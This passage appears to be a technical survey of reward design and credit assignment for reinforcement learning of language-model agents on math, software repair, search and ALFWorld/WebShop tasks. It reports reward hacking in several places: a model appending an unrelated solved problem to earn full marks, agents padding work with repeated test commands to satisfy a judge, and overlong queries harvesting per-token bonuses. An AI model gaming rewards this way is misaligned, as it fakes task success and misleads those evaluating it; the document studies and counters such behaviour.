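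The step judgments were still useful when training didn't reward them directly. With only the verdict as its reward, the model averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent when it was rewarded for matching the true answer. A third method gave credit only to steps judged correct in accepted solutions and steps judged incorrect in rejected ones. On the three benchmarks where Rahman and colleagues compared these methods, it scored 44.0 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, it too led to longer and longer solutions, in which the reward model found few mistakes.

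Without strict rules on format, the model could also exploit the reward model's verdict. In one case, it answered a question about a woman's morning walk incorrectly, then added an unrelated matrix multiplication and solved that, and the reward model gave the response full marks. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero while the training reward approached its maximum.

### Agents that repeat their tests

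An agent can pad its work with tool calls as well as words. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software and work in a command line. The agent first writes a plan. Other language models divide its work into stages, such as reproducing a bug or checking a fix, and turn each stage's goals into conditions. A stage earns β = 1 if it meets its conditions and −1 if not. A language model judges the conditions that a program can't check.

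One such condition may be that the agent repeatedly tries to fix and retest a program. The agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything. This padding works even when no scores are added up, because it looks like the behavior the judge is supposed to reward.

In reply, Wang and colleagues added rules that can only take reward away. A program penalizes a step if, for example, it

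- runs the same command for the third time in a row
- runs a command that does nothing, such as a pause
- prints fixed text without examining or changing anything
- repeats an earlier command in the same stage although nothing has changed since.

Since no rule gives a positive reward, the agent can't collect more by triggering the rules more often. The stage scores are also too small to make a failure look like a success. With an outcome α of 1 or −1, a step normally earns

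α + 0.5β after a success, and α + 0.2β after a failure

A step that follows the rules therefore earns at most −0.8 in a failed attempt and at least 0.5 in a successful one. If a step breaks a rule, its reward drops to −1 unless it was already lower. Training uses the stage scores and penalties only when all attempts at a task fail or at least 75 percent succeed, the cases where comparing outcomes gives little or unstable information.

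After 30 training steps with the penalties, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs. Without the penalties, it solved 49.4 percent, and it made 18.7 percent more tool calls and repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than before training.

Such rules catch only the patterns their designers anticipated. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar problem when one of their models began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving zero reward to solutions that a program identified as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. Such rules can also penalize useful work, since running an unreliable test three times in a row may be the right way to find out how often it fails.

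### Rewarding only the outcome

Some developers avoid these problems by not rewarding steps at all. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench and rewarded them only for completing the task. Other projects add rewards for correct formatting, choosing the expected tool or the share of calls that run successfully. Zhao and colleagues argue that such rewards discourage trial and error and encourage the agent to exploit the form of a tool call. With a reward for completion alone, any sequence of calls and messages that completes the task earns the same reward.

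Zhao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model improved from 50.2 to 67.3 percent on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and from 23.5 to 45.4 percent on the airline tasks. There was no sign of padding. The number of turns rose early in training and then leveled off at 21 to 23, responses stayed about the same length, and the agent made fewer calls to a tool that only records its thoughts. However, they don't report training a version with step rewards, so these results can't show that leaving out step rewards was better.

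Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call the sparsity of outcome rewards the root cause of credit assignment problems. For GRPO, the most direct drawback of these rewards is that a group in which every attempt fails gives the model no learning signal. With eight attempts per task, as Zhao and colleagues used, an agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time will fail all eight in about two groups out of three.

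The agent therefore has to be fairly capable before reinforcement learning starts. Zhao and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations, which human annotators and another language model had checked. Without this stage, the final agent scored 61.6 percent instead of 67.3 on the retail tasks. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, it scored 19.3 percent instead of 28.4, which was no better than before any training.

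Zhao and colleagues also had to make success easier to reach during training by dropping the benchmark's check that the agent had told the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. The check kept the model from learning to use the tools correctly. Without it, an agent earns full reward for exchanging an item correctly even if it never answers the customer's question.

Outcome-only training can also be unstable. Wang and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and no step rewards. Its success rate on software bugs rose for 15 training steps, then fell back near its starting level by training step 20. With their full method, it rose throughout the 30 training steps. They suspect that the outcome reward reinforced faulty steps in successful attempts. But the full method also compares steps within the same stage instead of whole attempts, so the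 step rewards may not account for all of the difference.

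## Paying search agents for confidence in the right answer

Developers who train search agents usually know the right answer to each training question. After each search, they can measure how likely a model is to give that answer and reward the agent for any increase. The agent then gets some reward for a search that finds good evidence, even if its final answer is wrong, so the model can still learn from a group of failed attempts.

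Two methods presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 work this way. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, call theirs IGPO. It uses the model in training to do the measuring. If the right answer has L tokens a₁ to a_L, the model's confidence after turn t is

ℓₜ = (1/L) · Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | question, episode up to turn t, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

and the reward for the search in turn t is

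gₜ = ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁

The final answer gets a separate reward for its word overlap with the correct answer, or a penalty if its format is wrong. IGPO normalizes both kinds of reward, then, for each turn, adds up the rewards from that turn to the last without discounting.

One example question asks for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The agent searched for Augusta Marie, then for her parents, then for her mother's date of birth, with gains of −0.39, +0.45 and +0.78. The last search made the answer's tokens about 2.2 times as likely on average. Although the first search had a negative gain, it gets a credit of 0.84 from the three gains before normalization, because its reward-to-go includes the gains from the two searches it led to.

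The other method comes from Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*. A "teacher," which is a frozen copy of the model, computes

Φ(S) = log Σₘ p(A⁽ᵐ⁾ | S)

where S is the conversation so far and the sum runs over all accepted answers A⁽ᵐ⁾. A turn that takes the conversation from Sₖ₋₁ to Sₖ earns α[Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)]. Xie and colleagues chose α so that these rewards averaged about 0.2 in size, compared with 1 for a right answer, and typically replaced the teacher with a newer copy every 200 training steps. TIPS uses PPO, while IGPO builds on GRPO.

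Both teams tested Qwen2.5 models on the same seven question-answering benchmarks, which include questions answerable with one search and "multi-hop" questions that require combining several facts. Wang and colleagues report F1, which measures word overlap, and Xie and colleagues report exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one.

| Method | Model size | GRPO | PPO | With confidence rewards |
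|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO (F1) | 3B | 32.3 | – | 48.9 |
| IGPO (F1) | 7B | 51.9 | 51.5 | 60.2 |
| TIPS (EM) | 3B | 30.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| TIPS (EM) | 7B | 28.5 | 37.3 | 41.7 |

### The confidence left at the end

If an agent makes n searches, its raw gains add up to ℓₙ − ℓ₀. The starting confidence ℓ₀ is the same for every attempt at a question, but the final confidence ℓₙ depends on what the agent did. Potential-based shaping would subtract ℓₙ when the episode ends. IGPO doesn't, so it also rewards the agent for ending its searches with the model confident in the right answer.

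Learning from failed groups depends on this leftover term. With a final correction, the gains would act only as a baseline, and the model would learn nothing on average from failed attempts. The leftover term also works surprisingly well on its own. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for the answer, the 7B model still scored 53.5, slightly above GRPO.

Xie and colleagues, in contrast, claim that TIPS leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Two of the conditions for this hold. Neither the shaping formula nor the training method discounts future rewards, and the teacher stays fixed within each episode. Replacing the teacher between batches does not violate the second condition.

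The proof assumes that the final potential is zero, but the final confidence varies from episode to episode. Xie and colleagues write that subtracting a constant from Φ can always make the final potential zero. One constant can't do this for every episode, and subtracting it leaves every difference Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁) unchanged. A correction would add a last reward of −αΦ(Sₙ), where Sₙ is the state after the last search. The pseudocode in their appendix computes only the differences. If the training code does the same, TIPS has the same leftover term as IGPO, multiplied by α.

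That term can change which policy is best. Suppose the right answer is a single token, and the model gives it with a probability equal to its measured confidence. One search strategy always leaves the model with a 50 percent chance of being right. Another leaves it with a 95 percent chance in seven attempts out of ten and a 1 percent chance in the other three, for an average of 66.8 percent. The second strategy is more accurate, but its average log-probability is −1.42, compared with −0.69 for the first. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the leftover term makes the first strategy optimal once α is above about 0.23, which is within the range of 0.05 to 0.3 that Xie and colleagues recommend.

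They make a similar mistake with a variant that gives a reward only when the teacher's confidence reaches a new high. Their formula for its return includes the highest confidence in the whole episode, which depends on the actions within a turn because those actions help determine what the agent finds. They treat this term as harmless because they assume it doesn't depend on those actions. The variant scored 35.2, below PPO's 37.3.

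The experiments with other teachers don't show whether the leftover term affected training. With a different model as the teacher, the 7B agent scored only 29 or 30. Either a leftover reward based on the wrong model's confidence or noise from a bad potential could have caused these low scores.

A corrected version of TIPS might still help. Its teacher is given the right answer and PPO's critic isn't, so the teacher's potential could remove noise that the critic can't.

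### How normalization puts a price on searching

IGPO subtracts the average gain μ from each gain and divides by the standard deviation σ. Both come from all the searches in a group of attempts at the same question. The normalized gains in an episode with n searches add up to

Σₜ (gₜ − μ)/σ = (ℓₙ − ℓ₀ − nμ)/σ

The term −nμ depends on how many searches the agent made. If μ is positive, every extra search subtracts μ/σ, and if negative, it adds |μ|/σ. The reward for the answer doesn't have this problem, because each episode has exactly one answer. PURE's faulty baseline had the same problem, and it pushed a math model to put its whole solution into one step.

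Suppose a group has two attempts, one with a single search and one with three. Both make the same first search, and the two extra searches find nothing.

| | First search lowers confidence: gains | Normalized total | First search raises confidence: gains | Normalized total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | −0.4 | −1 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Three searches | −0.4, 0, 0 | +1 | +0.4, 0, 0 | −1 |

In each case the two attempts end with the same confidence, but their totals differ by 2. That is as large as the gap between a right and a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right. The sign of μ depends on whether searching has helped with this question so far, so IGPO rewards useless searches on questions where searching has hurt and penalizes them where it has helped. The agent can earn the reward for extra searches without finding anything, though searching longer after a bad start may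 be sensible.

Dividing by σ also magnifies tiny differences, as it did for the math model that split its steps. Gains of +0.01 and −0.01 become +1 and −1.

*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares each search only with searches at the same position in other attempts at the question. First searches tend to raise confidence in the right answer most, so if all searches shared one average, later ones would score below it even when they were useful. With separate averages, a typical third search scores zero, the same as not making one, so whether the agent learns to keep searching depends mainly on the reward for the answer.

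The method also divides each sum of gains by the square root of the number of searches it covers. This keeps the credits at a similar scale but makes them depend on length again. A search with a score of +1 gets a credit of 1 if the agent answers next, but 0.71 if the agent first makes one more search with an average score.

On multi-hop questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 with IGPO and 46.0 with GRPO. It scored 46.3 with separate averages and 46.7 when the square root was added. The full method, which also allows larger updates for turns with higher gains, scored 48.1.

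### What else changes the model's confidence

A rise or fall in confidence doesn't prove whether a search found useful evidence. One of IGPO's training questions is "Who is the author of Childhood?" The reference answer is Leo Tolstoy, but Nathalie Sarraute also wrote a book with that title. When the agent found her book, the gain was −0.81. Wang and colleagues report that such ambiguous questions were common in their training data and the main reason IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6 percent of test questions. In an example from TIPS, a search returned the right answer, *Watchmen*, but got a small negative reward, which Xie and colleagues say may be noise.

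The model's own words can also raise its confidence. IGPO measures the change in confidence over a whole turn, including the reasoning before the search. If the model writes "this is probably Tolstoy," Tolstoy becomes more likely whatever the search returns. At first, guessing like this lowers the reward on average. If the chance of the right answer is 50 percent, and a guess moves it to 99 percent when right and 1 percent when wrong, the changes in log probability are +0.68 and −3.91. But training can make the right guess more likely on that question, and the model then earns the reward without searching any better. The model would also earn the full reward for finding a web page that reprints the question with its answer.

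Wang and colleagues tested whether IGPO encourages right answers with bad reasoning. They took questions that agents trained with IGPO and GRPO had both answered correctly, removed the final answers and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out the answer from the remaining reasoning. It succeeded on 92 percent of traces from the 7B IGPO agent and 89 percent from the GRPO agent, which suggests that the IGPO traces contained slightly more information. But a trace that names the right answer without evidence would also pass, so the test can't rule out that IGPO encourages such traces.

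*IG-Search*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), tries to isolate the effect of the search results. It compares the model's confidence after the real documents with its average confidence after three sets of documents from other questions:

gain = log π(answer | real documents) − average of log π(answer | random documents)

In both cases, the context also includes the model's short summary of the documents. Within each turn, the gain changes the credit of only the tokens in the search query.

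This comparison is still unreliable when the model can already answer the question without searching. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model searched for the completion year and found a text that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. Its confidence in the correct answer, 1889, was slightly lower than with random documents, so a good query got a gain of −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore set all gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero.

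When negative gains counted in full, the model learned to avoid searching. Its average score was 0.391, lower than the 0.403 it reached without a confidence reward. Reducing negative gains to a tenth of their size raised the score to 0.430, but it also rewards searches that don't help on average. If a search is equally likely to have a gain of +1 or −1, its average gain is zero, but its average reward is (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45.

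The agent doesn't seem to have exploited this. It made an average of 1.3 searches for single-hop questions and 2.4 for multi-hop ones, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for an agent trained without the step reward. An earlier version gave the full bonus to every token in a query, and the agent exploited it by writing unnecessarily long queries, much as the math models padded their solutions with steps. Dividing the bonus by the query's length fixed this.

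### Removing one search at a time

Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, wait until the agent has finished searching. They then replace one search and its results with a placeholder, keep everything else, and measure how much the model's confidence in the right answer falls:

credit for search t = ℓ(all searches) − ℓ(all searches except t)

They leave the agent's final answer out of the text, since it could give the right answer away.

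Zhu and colleagues argue that comparing confidence before and after a search can miss early evidence that becomes useful only later. This is true of the immediate gain, but IGPO adds the later gains to it. In the following examples, two searches together raise the probability of a one-token answer from 10 to 90 percent, a gain of 2.2 in natural log probability.

| What the two searches find | Immediate gains | IGPO credit before normalization | Leave-one-out credit |
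|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, both needed | 0, 2.2 | 2.2, 2.2 | 2.2, 2.2 |
| Nothing, then the answer | 0, 2.2 | 2.2, 2.2 | 0, 2.2 |
| The answer, then the answer again | 2.2, 0 | 2.2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Leaving one search out removes the noise in the second row, where IGPO also credits a search that found nothing. But if the agent checks its answer with another search, neither search gets any credit, because either one is enough without the other.

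LOTAPO also normalizes its credits within the group, which can give a helpful search negative credit if it helped less than average. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues set a credit to zero whenever normalization has changed its sign. If half the searches have a raw credit of 0.2 and half have 0.6, normalization gives roughly −1 and +1, and the rule changes these to 0 and +1. Searches then get +0.5 on average while the answer turn gets none of this credit, so the method is biased toward searching where it helps. IGPO penalizes extra searches in the same situation.

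Across seven datasets, LOTAPO's average EM was 0.326, which was 0.053 higher than IGPO's in the same comparison.

### Searching too much, and answering from memory

Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces behavior that has little to do with searching well. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked a copy of Wikipedia that many researchers use to train search agents. It lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. An agent trained only on outcomes still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from what the model already knew. In 866 cases, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced whatever searches happened to come before a correct answer. IGPO had 698 such cases.

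Adding the missing documents raised the outcome-only agent's average EM from 43.7 to 49.5 and IGPO's from 43.7 to 49.1. Both gains were far larger than the difference between the two methods.

With the complete collection and a limit of four tool calls, the IGPO agent made 2.99 searches per question and the outcome-only agent made 1.72. Many of the extra searches were redundant. On a separate set of questions, 40 percent of the documents the IGPO agent retrieved had already appeared in earlier searches, compared with 4 percent for the outcome-only agent. When an untrained model wrote its own queries from the IGPO agent's search histories, 36 percent of the documents it retrieved were repeats, so most of the repetition seems to come from continuing to search rather than from worse queries.

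Training on outcome rewards alone didn't improve the agent's queries either. They retrieved 37 percent of the supporting documents, while the untrained model, given the same histories, wrote queries that retrieved 42 percent.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the extra searches to IGPO rewarding gains in confidence even when the final answer is wrong. Rewarding a search only if the agent succeeds would remove that incentive, but it would also remove the learning signal from groups in which every attempt fails. The agent could still add useless searches to successful attempts. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time and each search earns 0.1 after a success, a useless extra search still earns 0.08 on average.

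Their explanation also doesn't fit all of their results. When they doubled the batch size, the same model trained with IGPO made only 1.47 searches per question. Another model made exactly one. Normalization's effect on each search's reward could push the agent toward more or fewer searches, depending on the sign of μ, but Zhao and colleagues don't report μ.

### Do the gains hold up?

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, IGPO's large advantage over GRPO disappeared. They trained agents using five combinations of three base models and two tool-call formats. Rewarding only the outcome gave the best average in three combinations, and IGPO did so in none. IGPO ranged from 0.5 points above the outcome-only agent to 15.8 below it. The worst result came from a base model without instruction training, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that such a model's confidence is too unreliable to use as a reward.

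Small differences in this comparison mean little, because doubling the batch size in one combination raised the outcome-only score from 39.6 to 44.9. The original study also used a different setup, with Google searches, up to ten turns and twice as many sampled attempts per question.

Chen and colleagues, who were testing IGPO against their own method, also found it close to GRPO. Across three models, IGPO's average differed from GRPO's by −1.1 to +0.3 points on multi-hop questions and +0.2 to +0.3 on single-hop ones. They describe a version of IGPO that uses probabilities instead of their logarithms and normalizes the gains together with the outcome rewards. In Wang and colleagues' tests, that version scored 58.7 with the 7B model, 1.5 points below the final version, so the choice of version probably doesn't explain why the advantage of about 8 points disappeared.

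The comparison of TIPS with GRPO uses a weak baseline, because Xie and colleagues' GRPO run collapsed during training. Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with ordinary GRPO and a similar local search engine, and it averaged 45.0 EM on the same seven benchmarks, higher than the 41.7 for TIPS. The two training setups differ, so this doesn't show that GRPO is better. The comparison with PPO is more informative, because Xie and colleagues ran it with five models from two families, and TIPS improved EM by 7 to 34 percent.

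## Comparing actions taken from the same state

The confidence rewards for search agents require the developer to know the right answer. Another way to assign credit to single steps uses only the final scores. Several attempts at a task often pass through the same state, and if the agent takes different actions there, the developer can compare the final scores that followed each action.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, built GiGPO, the method in the earlier cleaning example, on this idea. Like GRPO, it samples a group of episodes, usually eight, from the same starting point. It then looks for states that occur more than once, in different episodes or within one, and collects the actions the agent took there. Each visit gets a step advantage based on its discounted reward-to-go, Rₜ:

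A_step = (Rₜ − mean of Rₜ over all visits to this state) / F

where F is either the standard deviation over those visits or simply 1. The step's credit is

A = A_episode + ω · A_step

where A_episode is the usual GRPO advantage and ω is 1 in the experiments. The method needs no critic and no extra episodes. If no state repeats, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online store. In one episode, the agent opens the second product on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product and buys it. In another, it goes from the same results page to the next page and never finds the right product. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the discounted returns are 0.95 for opening the first product, 0.86 for opening the second and 0 for going to the next page. Normalized,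 they become +0.81, +0.60 and −1.41. The ranking is right, but opening the wrong product still gets positive credit because the agent recovered, and only the discount makes that credit lower than the credit for opening the right one.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for the version that divides by the standard deviation:

| Model | Benchmark | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
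|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 51.5 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 72.8 |

These gains are large, but the experimental setup also has large effects. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model with ordinary GRPO and reported 81.8 percent success on ALFWorld and 72.2 percent on WebShop. The WebShop result is higher than GiGPO's in the table. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the small GiGPO agent's WebShop success rose from 66.5 to 73.2 percent when it could see its last four steps instead of its last two.

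### Why the comparison works

Suppose that all visits to a state match in everything that affects the future, and that there is no discounting. The mean return after these visits then estimates V(s), and the return after one visit, where the agent took action a, is a sample of Q(s, a). Subtracting the mean from that return gives a sample of the true advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). With many visits, the average of these samples for each action approaches that action's true advantage.

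GiGPO adds this to the episode's advantage, which uses the average from the start as its baseline. Without normalization, the sum is

(R − b_start) + (R − b_state) = 2 · (R − (b_start + b_state)/2)

This is twice the credit that a baseline halfway between the two would give. In the earlier example, where the exchange agent either checks the stock or writes at once, b_start is 0.3 and b_state is 0.7, so GiGPO's baseline is 0.5. After correcting for the doubling, the variance of a single update is 0.06, compared with 0.09 for GRPO and 0.05 for a perfect critic, so GiGPO removes three quarters of the variance that a perfect critic would remove. States without a match get only the episode's advantage, which is about half as much credit, but this doesn't change how the actions rank.

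Keeping the episode's advantage gives unmatched steps some credit. Feng and colleagues found that removing either the episode's advantage or the step advantage lowered success substantially. However, He and colleagues found that adding the episode's advantage to their own version of the step advantage lowered most results.

In ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of the states in a group of episodes recurred, but not all of these visits are independent samples. Early in training, 5.6 percent of the states had at least 50 visits, an average of more than six for each of the eight episodes. Feng and colleagues attribute such repetition to invalid actions and loops. Suppose one failed episode visits a state 43 times, and six of the other seven episodes visit it once each and succeed. The mean return across these visits is 0.12 without discounting, although six of the eight episodes succeeded.

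### The lucky action

Even when the states match exactly, comparing actions can mislead if the state was visited only a few times. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight episodes reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and succeeds, so B has the higher success rate based on a single episode.

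The mean return is 7/8 = 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each success gets (1 − 0.875)/0.33 = +0.38, and the one failure gets −0.875/0.33 = −2.65. Action A therefore averages (6 · 0.38 − 2.65)/7 = −0.05 and B gets +0.38, so the update favors B based on a single attempt.

Their method, ECPO, makes two corrections. It first pulls each action's average return toward the state's mean, more strongly if the agent has rarely tried the action:

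adjusted return = (n · action's average + κ · state's mean) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times the agent took the action, and κ is 2. This gives (6 + 1.75)/9 = 0.86 for A and (1 + 1.75)/3 = 0.92 for B. The gap in estimated success shrinks from 0.14 to 0.06. But ECPO then divides by the standard deviation of the adjusted returns, which is only 0.03, so the gap in credit is wider than GiGPO's.

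The second correction, the variance gate, multiplies the step advantage by

ρ = tanh(N/2) · B/(B + W)

where N is the number of visits, B is the variance in returns between actions, and W is the variance among visits with the same action. In the example, B is 0.002 and W is 0.107, so ρ is about 0.02. Whether an episode succeeded had little to do with the choice between A and B, so the step advantage almost disappears.

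| Step credit | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | −0.05 | +0.38 |
| ECPO after shrinkage and normalization | −0.45 | +1.34 |
| ECPO after the variance gate | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| ECPO with the floor from the experiments | −0.22 | +0.67 |

The last row reflects an implementation detail. In their experiments, Li, Zhou and colleagues gave no step credit to states before a depth of 7 in an episode. In later states where the agent had tried at least two actions and the returns varied, they kept ρ at 0.5 or higher. If the example came from such a state, ECPO would reward the lucky action more than GiGPO does.

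The gate can also give a high weight to weak evidence. If the agent tries two actions once each and only one attempt succeeds, W is zero because neither action has a second visit to compare. The gate then gives a weight of tanh(1) = 0.76, although two attempts provide almost no evidence about which action is better.

Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that GiGPO systematically rewards rare, lucky actions too much, but their proof covers only the groups in which the rare action succeeds. Suppose B succeeds half the time and A still succeeds in six of its seven tries in each group. B gets 0.38 when it succeeds and −1.73 when it fails, so its average credit is −0.68. Over many groups, B becomes less likely, as it should, because it succeeds less often than A. The excess credit for lucky actions therefore comes mainly from finite samples, not from the expected update.

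This problem may still grow as training goes on. Once an agent favors one action, it tries the alternatives only occasionally, which produces lopsided groups like the one in the example. The share of repeated states with lopsided groups rose from 9 to 28 percent during training.

ECPO outperformed GiGPO in all four main comparisons. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 87.5 to 92.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 64.6 to 71.9 percent on WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose by 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 points on WebShop. The smaller model reached 89.8 percent on ALFWorld with shrinkage alone and 89.6 percent with the gate alone. These tests don't vary the depth rule or the floor, so part of the gain may come from ignoring repeated states early in the episode.

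### States that only look alike

Two visits to a state can also look the same when the agent has different amounts of work left. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, describe an ALFWorld task in which the agent stands at the same countertop twice with empty hands. By the second visit, it has found and moved an object it needs. They warn that actions taken after more progress can have a higher success rate because of that progress, while useful earlier actions look worse than they are.

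Whether this misdirects training depends on how a method uses the match. Suppose the agent succeeds 40 percent of the time from the early visit and 80 percent from the late one, whatever it does next. It opens the fridge in 20 percent of early visits and 80 percent of late ones, and otherwise opens a drawer. If both kinds of visit are equally common, the agent succeeds 72 percent of the time after opening the fridge and 48 percent after opening a drawer, so the fridge looks 24 points better even though the choice doesn't affect success.

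Without normalization, GiGPO subtracts the overall mean of 0.6 from each visit's return. Early visits get −0.2 on average and late visits +0.2, whichever action the agent took, so the average update favors neither action. The false match adds noise, just as GRPO's baseline does at later turns.

ECPO instead averages the returns of all visits with the same action. Before normalization, every visit where the agent opened the fridge gets credit based on 0.72, and every visit where it opened the drawer gets credit based on 0.48. This pushes the agent toward the fridge in both situations, and more data won't correct it. Averaging by action reduces noise if the states match but introduces bias if they don't.

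He et al. compared GiGPO's advantages with those from groups matched on both current state and recent history. They found clear differences and concluded that GiGPO's estimates are badly biased. But part of any difference is the same for all actions in a given situation and cancels in the update. The fully matched groups were also small, so their estimates were noisy.

### Matching the history

HGPO (He et al.) compares each step with others in several nested groups. The widest group contains all visits to the current state. The next also requires the previous state to match, and so on, up to K previous states. HGPO computes the step's advantage within each group and averages the results with weights proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the strictest match counts most. With K = 2, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

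Few steps match in both their current state and their recent history. With K = 4, about 90 percent of WebShop steps shared their current state with another step, but only 9 percent also shared all four previous states, compared with 19 percent on ALFWorld. Training on fully matched steps alone failed. He and colleagues give a proof that mixing the groups balances bias against variance, but the proof assumes the groups' estimates are independent, even though each group contains the next.

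HGPO raised the small model's WebShop success from GiGPO's 66.5 percent to 71.5 percent with K = 2, and from 73.2 to 78.1 percent with K = 4. With the larger model, the gains were 0.9 and 1.5 points. The nested groups didn't always help. Using only the widest group lowered the small model's ALFWorld success with K = 4 from 94.9 to 91.1 percent, but raised its WebShop success with K = 2 from 71.5 to 73.2 percent.

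HGPO relies on the last few states containing all the relevant history. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps, so two visits to the countertop may still match even if the agent moved the object ten steps before one of them.

Fan and Liu (2026) report in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that, when they matched states on history, 33.7 percent of WebShop steps and 44.5 percent of ALFWorld steps in their training runs got no credit from comparisons, because nothing matched or all matching visits had the same return. To give these steps credit, they use the change in estimated value, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is the average return of matching or similar states. The estimate for the next state depends on the action, and no later term cancels its error, so a wrong estimate can favor the wrong action. ALFWorld success still rose from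 87.8 percent, for the best method they reran, to 90.1 percent, and WebShop success rose from 67.6 to 71.5 percent.

SALT matches steps by the last three actions and observations. If several episodes contain the same step, with the same action and result, SALT gives each copy the average of those episodes' advantages. All other steps keep their episode's advantage.

This averaging matters mainly when the copies' text differs, for example when the agent reasons differently before taking the same action. If the copies have the same prompt and text, as in shared beginnings, their gradients are identical, and averaging their advantages gives the same total update as GRPO alone. Adding SALT to GRPO raised the small model's success rate from 81.8 to 85.2 percent on ALFWorld and from 72.2 to 74.7 percent on WebShop. But adding it to RLOO, a similar method, lowered the larger model's WebShop success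 rate from 76.8 to 75.2 percent.

### Matching progress or wording

Zhang and colleagues' method, MCGPO, matches visits by a summary of the state and a list of what the agent has achieved, so it would separate the two visits to the countertop. The method assumes the developer can list the relevant achievements and detect them. On WebShop, the list comes from the program that scores purchases, which has access to the customer's requirements.

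MCGPO splits the eight episodes in half. It picks pairs of different actions from matching situations in one half and uses the other half to estimate which action succeeds more often. This prevents a chance success or failure in an episode from determining how that episode's own actions are ranked. An extra term in the training objective then raises the probability of the action with the higher estimate relative to the other.

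The evidence for each pair is thin. In three WebShop runs with the small Qwen2.5 model, 91 percent of the 1,990 pairs relied on a coarser match that leaves out details such as the exact product. In 78 percent, one of the two actions appeared in only one episode. MCGPO cuts the weight of such pairs to a third, but a lucky success can still decide which action it favors. Because MCGPO pools outcomes by action, any relevant difference that the coarse match misses can also bias the comparison.

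The researchers added MCGPO to GraphGPO, which credits steps for bringing the agent closer to a successful end state. With Qwen2.5 models, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 points, and all four 95 percent confidence intervals included zero. With two Qwen3 models on WebShop, success rose by 4.0 and 5.2 points and improved in all six pairs of runs.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, don't require an exact match. Their method, ProxMO, compares each step with the same-numbered step in every other episode and gives more weight to states with similar wording:

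baseline for episode i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Rⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(similarityᵢⱼ / 0.1)

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how many distinctive words two states share. The method relies on similarly worded states having similar prospects, but "in stock" and "not in stock" differ by only one word. Treating such states as similar adds noise rather than bias, because a state's wording doesn't depend on the action that follows.

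ProxMO is meant to give useful credit to states without an exact match. But the sum it uses as a step's baseline appears to include the step's own episode, which always has a similarity of 1. If the other seven states have a similarity of 0.5, the step's own return makes up about 95 percent of its baseline. The step gets only about 5 percent of the difference between its return and the average return of the others, so a state without close neighbors still gets almost no step credit.

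With the small model, ProxMO succeeded on 90.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 67.1 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 85.2 and 62.3 percent for GiGPO. ProxMO combines similarity weighting with an adjustment to each episode's advantage based on the task's difficulty. Removing either part lowered success on ALFWorld, and removing the similarity weighting lowered it more.

### Branching from a saved state

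If the developer can save the environment, the agent can return to the same state and try again. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this at every turn. It runs one episode, saving the environment before each turn, and then works backward from the last turn. At each turn, the agent continues several times from the saved state to the end of the episode. The credit for that turn in each continuation is the continuation's score minus the average score of the group. Training updates the agent's weights before moving to the next earlier turn, so continuations from there already use the behavior learned at later turns.

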